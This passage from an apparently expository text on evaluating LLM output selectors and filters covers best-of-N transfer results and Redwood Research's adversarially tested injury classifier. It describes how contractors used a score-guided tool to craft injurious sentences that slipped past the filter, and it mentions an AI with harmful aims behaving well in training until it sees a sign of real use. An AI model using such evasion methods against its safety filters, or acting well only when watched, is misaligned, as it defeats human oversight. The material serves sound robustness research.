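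A stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot. Zhou and colleagues found that as the generator improved, the judges caught far fewer of its wrong answers but accepted only slightly more of its correct ones. Iyengar found the same pattern with programming tests, as described earlier.

Upgrading the generator may improve the delivered outputs less than its single-draw accuracy suggests. Gemma2-27B is more accurate than Gemma2-9B on a single draw, but when GPT-4o filtered the answers of both, the gap between them shrank by about three-quarters, leaving Gemma2-27B slightly ahead.

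A selector trained on a weak generator's outputs can also work well on a stronger generator's. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to read a list of candidate solutions and name the best. They trained one version on mathematics problems and another on programming tasks. All the training candidates came from Qwen3-1.7B, and at most half of those in each list were correct. They then had both versions choose among eight candidates from this model and from two larger ones. The mathematics rows are averages over three sets of competition problems, and the code rows are for LiveCodeBench.

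| Subject and generator | One draw | Untrained selector | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1% | 37.9% | 51.8% | 42.6% | 61.1% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 58.5% | 60.4% | 69.9% | 64.2% | 76.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 61.9% | 66.0% | 73.5% | 67.6% | 77.8% |
| Code, Qwen3-1.7B | 33.5% | 34.7% | 36.5% | 36.8% | 45.6% |
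| Code, Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | 52.0% | 53.4% | 52.7% | 66.3% |
| Code, Qwen3-8B | 55.8% | 55.6% | 56.3% | 56.5% | 67.0% |

In mathematics, the selector transferred well to larger generators. A perfect selector would have gained 25 points over a single draw for the smallest generator, and the selector trained on mathematics achieved 63% of that gain. It also achieved 63% of the possible gain for the middle generator and 73% for the largest, although it had never seen either model's solutions in training.

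On code, the selector trained on code achieved 28% of the possible gain for the smallest generator but only 5% and 7% for the two larger ones. An untrained selector with 8 billion parameters showed a similar decline, from 64% to 29% and 22%. This fits the finding that strong generators make subtler mistakes. Mathematics may be different because a selector that reads all eight solutions can see which final answer is most common, which it cannot do with programs. A plain majority vote gets 70.2% on the largest generator's mathematics solutions, 3 points less than the trained selector.

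### From one subject to another

In the same table, training the selector on code raised accuracy in mathematics by 2 to 5 points over the untrained selector, while training it on mathematics raised accuracy there by 8 to 14. On code, the selector trained on mathematics did about as well as the one trained on code. Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics transfers better. Learning to select brought smaller gains on code than in mathematics. They suggest this is because unit tests give noisier labels than checking a final answer, and because judging a program requires attention to more things, such as unusual inputs and running time.

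The selector trained on mathematics matched the one trained on code, but this transfer is less impressive than it sounds because the code-trained selector was itself of little use. On code, neither improved on the untrained selector by more than about 2 points, and for the larger generators both missed close to or more than 90% of the possible gain.

Other studies support transfer from mathematics to code. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), process reward models, which score a solution step by step, were trained only on mathematics. These models improved results on programming benchmarks by an average of 4% and did about as well as those trained on code.

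Transfer from code to other subjects sometimes works as well. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model trained only on code that outscored an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better response. The scores were 76.9 to 73.6 on code, 79.9 to 75.0 on mathematics, and 83.0 to 80.6 on ordinary chat. Toshniwal and colleagues found weak transfer, but the two studies used different training methods and tests, so their results don't contradict each other. High scores on tests like RM-Bench also do not guarantee good results in best-of-N.

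The selector in *AgentV-RL* was trained on mathematics too. It scored 70.9 on LiveCodeBench and 66.0 on HotpotQA, compared with 57.1 and 40.0 for the untrained model. Part of this gain may come from its longer checking procedure and its access to Python, which it can use on any subject, rather than from its training on mathematics.

Changing the subject of the questions can also reverse which of two selectors performs better. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models on solutions to MATH problems, using versions of GPT-4 as both generator and selector. The outcome model learned to predict whether a solution reached the right final answer, and the process model learned from about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. Each reward model then chose among 100 solutions per question on recent American exams, which were too new to be in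 the generator's training data.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

Lightman and colleagues conclude that the process model still works on questions from a modestly different source, and it came first on every exam. The outcome model beat the majority vote overall but lost to it on three of the four exams. Its whole advantage came from the contest problems, which most resemble those in MATH. The samples are small, and the vote's 11-point lead in calculus is only five questions. Still, someone who read only the overall scores would choose the outcome model over the vote for a chemistry course, where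 the vote did slightly better.

Selection can help on several subjects, but much more on some than on others. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, one method of scoring candidates raised accuracy from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME problems, from 52.0% to 73.3% on another mathematics contest, and from 23.5% to 33.0% on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of real software issues. These gains removed about 65%, 44% and 12% of the failures, respectively. A developer who assumed that the AIME reduction would carry over to software would expect a failure rate of 27% on SWE-Bench Lite, but the measured rate was 67%.

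### Checking a selector on new questions

A drop in the share of outputs a filter accepts can be a sign, visible without any labels, that the generator has become less accurate. In the first example, the share falls from 47.5% to 13.5% when the generator's accuracy drops from 50% to 10%. If the filter's error rates have not changed, a developer can use the new share to calculate the generator's accuracy and then the failure rate, which is 33%.

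This calculation is too optimistic if the filter has also become worse. In the third row of the first table, false accepts have doubled and the filter accepts 18% of outputs. Someone who assumed the old error rates would infer that the generator is right 15% of the time and that 24% of accepted outputs are failures, but 50% of accepted outputs are actually failures. The extra false accepts raise the acceptance rate, and the calculation mistakes that increase for more correct outputs.

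A few labels are enough to detect a change this large. In a sample of 20 accepted outputs, each for a different question from the new source, four or more failures would occur only about 2% of the time if the failure rate were 5%, but 94% of the time if it were 33%. Finding the cause requires labeling a second sample, drawn from the candidates before selection, that includes both accepted and rejected ones. These labels give estimates of the generator's accuracy and the filter's two error rates on the new questions. If the filter produces scores, the labels also show whether a different threshold would solve the problem.

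## Testing with examples written to fool the selector

In an adversarial test, people or programs write examples to make a selector fail. If the selector is a filter, they look for a bad output that it accepts. One confirmed example proves that such failures exist, and the time or number of attempts it took shows how hard they are to find. Neither shows how often the filter fails in ordinary use, because the searcher picked the example for being a failure. Importance sampling also concentrates on failure-prone inputs, but the evaluator knows the probability of drawing each one and can correct for it. The evaluator can't make that correction for examples people write, because nobody knows the probability that a person would write a particular sentence.

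Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, ran both ordinary and adversarial tests on the same filter in 2022. The models are tiny by current standards, but the study allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of test.

### The story filter

Ziegler and colleagues built this filter to stop a story generator from adding injuries. Redwood was interested in future AI systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic, and it used an injury to represent the catastrophe.

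A sentence broke the rule if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the excerpt had suggested. The injury had to begin by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or cut. Illness and death also counted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, there were eight pages of guidance on unusual cases, under which injuries to vampires counted but injuries to skeletons and zombies did not.

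The generator was GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained further on fan fiction. The classifier was a 304-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a model for analysing text. The researchers trained it on 166,210 labelled examples, about 10% of them injurious. Contractors could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the researchers treated "unsure" as "yes" in training to make the classifier cautious.

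The researchers then trained three more classifiers, adding a new batch of adversarial examples each time. The first batch contained 1,492 examples that contractors had written by hand, and the second contained 12,514 paraphrases by GPT-3. The third contained 4,904 examples that contractors made by rewriting injurious ones with a search tool, which showed them the classifier's score and suggested edits that might lower it. Each batch replaced an equal number of ordinary examples, so all four classifiers were trained on the same number of examples.

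Each classifier used the strictest threshold that left story quality almost unchanged. The filter accepted a sentence only if the classifier estimated the chance of an injury at less than about 0.2%.

### Results on ordinary outputs

The ordinary test set contained 100,033 generated sentences, of which 2,447 were injurious. Two people labelled each sentence, and a third decided when they disagreed. The table shows how many injurious sentences each classifier missed and its delivered failure rate, which the researchers estimated by weighting the accepted examples.

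| Adversarial examples in training | Injuries missed | Delivered failures per 100,000 | 95% interval | Harmless sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 2 | 3.0 | 0 to 7.0 | 25.5% |
| Handwritten | 3 | 4.9 | 0 to 10.0 | 27.0% |
| Handwritten and paraphrased | 2 | 3.4 | 0 to 8.0 | 27.8% |
| All three batches | 2 | 2.2 | 0 to 5.6 | 24.5% |

Without a filter, about 2,400 sentences in 100,000 were injurious, so the baseline filter had cut failures about 800-fold before any adversarial training. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reduction to the strict thresholds.

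The differences in failure rate between the four classifiers could easily be due to chance. But the test was too small to rule out even a large effect of adversarial training on ordinary outputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3.0 to 1.5 failures per 100,000, the researchers would have needed about 1.6 million labelled outputs for each classifier.

The few failures were also mostly doubtful. In one, a character tells another that he "didn't look so good last time I saw you", which could mean that he had been injured or drunk. The four classifiers missed four different sentences between them. The researchers considered only one of these clearly injurious, and the final classifier caught it. Excluding doubtful cases would have left the final classifier with no failures in this test.

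The generator was also trained only on the beginning of an alphabetical archive, so stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider were overrepresented. Ziegler told Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the ordinary test might therefore cover only particular kinds of injury.

### The time it takes to find a failure

For the adversarial test, contractors rewrote injurious examples until the filter accepted them, and other people checked that the results were still injurious. In the main experiment, the researchers gave each contractor a randomly chosen classifier each day, without saying which one. They divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of failures found. A smaller experiment compared searches with and without the tool.

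| Average time per failure (95% interval) | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the search tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, with or without the tool. This is a clear improvement, but a small one if the filter has to withstand a determined person. At 26 minutes per failure, someone could still find about 90 failures in a 40-hour week.

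Search times mean little without a description of the tools used. Contractors with the tool took 26 minutes to fool the final classifier, not much longer than the 20 minutes they needed to fool the baseline classifier without it, so the tool cancelled most of the benefit of the training.

The failures found also depend on who is searching. Most of the contractors' examples described injuries indirectly, but a Redwood researcher using the same tool took about an hour to find one in which a character unambiguously dies. Ziegler told Filan that the contractors had relied on a handful of strategies and that there were almost certainly others.

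A program can repeat a search more consistently than people can, and its effort can be measured in steps instead of minutes. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used such searches to test reward models and models that rank search results. For a reward model, most of their searches edit a response that people had rejected until it scores higher than the one people preferred. The program tests 256 versions at each step, for up to 512 steps. The researchers warn that smaller searches can make a model look much more robust than it is.

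They record a failed search as 512 steps, which makes the average too low for robust models. Suppose 50 of 100 searches succeed after an average of 100 steps and the rest stop at 512. The recorded average is 306 steps. Dividing the total steps by the number of successes, as Redwood did with time, gives 612. This estimates the average number of steps needed to find one failure, if longer searches would keep succeeding at the same rate. Reporting the share of searches that succeed within the step limit, as Tamber and colleagues also do, avoids that assumption.

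### Disagreement about borderline examples

Labellers disagreed on 391 ordinary test examples (0.39%) and 351 adversarial ones (10.2%). A rate of 10.2% implies about 3,440 adversarial examples, but the final adversarial test set had only 1,584, and the paper does not explain the difference. If all 351 came from that set, the rate would be 22%.

People rarely disagreed about the ordinary examples because most of these sentences are obviously harmless. Even so, there was one disagreement for every six injurious sentences. Each classifier had only two or three misses, so judging a few sentences differently could have doubled the measured failure rate or reduced it to zero.

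Adversarial examples cause more disagreement because of how people search for them. The contractors had to lower the classifier's score while keeping the sentence injurious, and the easiest way was often to make the injury less clear. A miscommunication with the company that supplied the labels made this worse by leaving the test without an "unsure" option, and many borderline examples counted as failures.

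A narrower rule would therefore have made failures harder to find. The search times may also understate the benefit of the training, because the contractors took longer and found milder failures. One researcher rated ten examples aimed at each classifier, without knowing which classifier each was for, and found those for the later classifiers somewhat less severe. Ziegler told Filan that the project should have used a narrow rule to measure failures and a wider one for training, leaving a safety margin between them.

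### Redwood's later assessment

In September 2022, Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the tone of Redwood's first announcement had been too positive and had given a misleading impression. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random samples, and flagrant failures remained. A colleague using the search tool had taken about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character "died instantly". The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough for the filter to accept the sentence.

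In the post, Ziegler also questions the improvement in search times, suspecting that the classifier had partly learned to give higher injury scores to text in the style of the adversarial examples, without getting better at recognising injuries elsewhere. Training would have encouraged this because about 62% of the examples made with the tool were injurious, compared with 10% of the initial ones, so the style alone was strong evidence of an injury. The filter rejects anything with more than about a 0.2% chance of injury, so a slightly higher score based on style would often be enough for rejection.

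A follow-up check fits this explanation. The researchers tested the classifier on tool-made examples held out from training. Most were injurious, but the classifier put the chance of an injury below 50% for more than 99% of them. Any the filter rejected had therefore only moved from a very low score to a fairly low one. This isn't conclusive, because a small model might also give low scores to injuries it has only partly learned to recognize. A more direct test would be to write harmless sentences in the same style and see whether the trained classifier rejects more of them than the baseline does.

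Ziegler does not think the project proved that adversarial training cannot work, because Redwood could have done several things differently. It rewarded contractors for examples with low classifier scores rather than for examples with severe injuries, so the training data contained few flagrant failures. It also retrained the classifier only a few times. If it had retrained more often, on smaller batches, the classifier might have quickly learned to resist each tactic, forcing the contractors to find new ones.

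### Would a larger model have solved the problem?

Some failures occurred because the classifier did not understand what the text implied. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which a character must press a button before a timer runs out, or a crate will crush her legs. The next sentence says only that the timer ran out, and the classifier missed the injury that a reader would infer. Ziegler and colleagues agreed that larger models would do substantially better, but they expected the basic problem to remain because even the best models of the time missed many things that people understand.

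In a comment on dmz's post, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 recognised the injury in the flagrant example when told to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was unsurprising, since the search had targeted a different model. He argued that the important question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking the new model with the same tools.

The reply is right that a fair comparison requires a new search against each filter, with the same effort. Suppose two filters each accept 1% of cleverly disguised injuries, and their errors are independent. If a searcher collects 100 examples that the first filter accepts, the second will accept only about one of them. The second filter will look a hundred times better, although the two are equally good.

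Pope pointed out that GPT-3 also gave the wrong answer when asked directly, so the failure was not limited to one small classifier. GPT-3 was reliable only when it reasoned step by step, which suggests that checking a text in stages may remove a weakness that models share. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one example of this kind and Pope had adjusted the instructions after another wording gave erratic results. Pope also said it would be interesting to see how hard it was to fool a classifier that reasons this way. Current models would probably recognise the injury easily, but that would not show how long it would take to find new examples that fool them.

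### Hard to break and rarely failing

A filter that is hard to break may still fail often. People trying to break it will quickly find a common failure only if they look where ordinary failures occur and recognise a failure when they see one. Redwood's contractors reused a few strategies, so they could have missed a type of failure that was common in ordinary stories.

The inference also assumes that the search was long enough. If someone reads one delivered output every ten seconds for 26 minutes and finds no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate. A long search that includes ordinary outputs makes a very high failure rate unlikely, but 26 minutes is far too short to support a claim about a rate of one failure in 100,000.

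Finally, frequent failures may be hard to find if they follow no pattern. Redwood's baseline filter delivered about 3 failures per 100,000 outputs, and contractors with the tool took 13 minutes to find one. Suppose another filter accepts one injurious sentence in 500, and its scores don't help a searcher find which one. About 5 in 100,000 of the generator's ordinary sentences would be injurious and get through. A searcher who tries one rewrite every five seconds would need about 42 minutes to find a failure, so this filter would be harder to break than the baseline even though it fails more often.

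A filter that rarely fails can still be easy to break. Finding one failure of Redwood's baseline filter by reading delivered outputs would take about 33,000 outputs on average, or more than 90 hours at ten seconds each, but a contractor with the tool needed 13 minutes. There are so many possible sentences that even if only a tiny share of them are failures, the number of failures is huge, and a searcher can use the classifier's scores to see which edits bring a sentence closer to one.

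Newer models show the same contrast. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that repeating identical requests to a model that makes automatic decisions changed 0.17% of its correct decisions, while deliberately chosen edits changed 46.3%.

Redwood used both tests because they address different dangers. Ziegler told Filan that an AI system with harmful aims might behave well in training and wait for a clear sign that it was in real use. Adversarial tests are meant to find failures that depend on unusual inputs like that sign. A system that could not tell training from real use might misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably not happen in testing. Finding such failures requires very large samples of ordinary outputs or the methods for rare failures described earlier.

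### Whether robustness carries over to other attacks

Developers want training on one set of adversarial examples to protect against others. Redwood's classifiers gained some of this protection. As Ziegler and colleagues added more batches of adversarial examples to the training data, the classifiers accepted fewer of the examples that contractors had aimed at other classifiers. But examples aimed at the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This suggests that the training removed some weaknesses and left others, without creating many new ones. All these examples came from contractors using the same tool, though, so the result does not show that the classifiers are protected against examples found by a different kind of search.

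Other researchers have found that training on one kind of attack also makes others less successful. *destroR* (2025) tested Bangla text classifiers against five attacks that change the wording but are meant to preserve the meaning. Training on all the kinds together worked best, but the strongest attack still succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 56.2% after narrower training. Both figures come from adversarially trained models, so they do not show how much the training helped overall.

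Tamber and colleagues, by contrast, found that training against one kind of attack often gave poor protection against another. One likely reason for the difference is that their attacks were more varied than those on the Bangla models, which all worked by rewording. Some of their attacks changed individual words or characters, while others inserted unrelated text, and learning to resist changed words did little to protect a model against inserted text. Combining several kinds of training worked better, sometimes protecting a model more against an attack than training on that attack alone. It also improved the models' ordinary performance.

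The success rates for these attacks are not directly comparable. An edited response has to outscore a better one to count as a success, but an inserted sentence only has to raise the score of a good response by any amount. A model could do badly on the insertion test without ever ranking a bad response above a good one.

A developer who stops training when one attack no longer works has learned little about whether other attacks would. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to write responses that a reward model overrated. They added about 1,000 of these to the training data as examples of bad responses, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded and they stopped. Tamber and colleagues point out that the study did not test the resulting reward models against standard attacks.

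To measure carry-over, a developer can leave one kind of attack out of the training data and then search for new attacks of that kind on the trained selector, using the same tools and budget as in the search against the untrained selector. Reusing examples written for an older version takes less work but makes the new selector look too good, for the same reason that GPT-3's success on a single known failure is weak evidence of how hard it is to fool. The developer also has to check how many good outputs the trained selector rejects, because a selector that has only become stricter would resist every kind of attack better.
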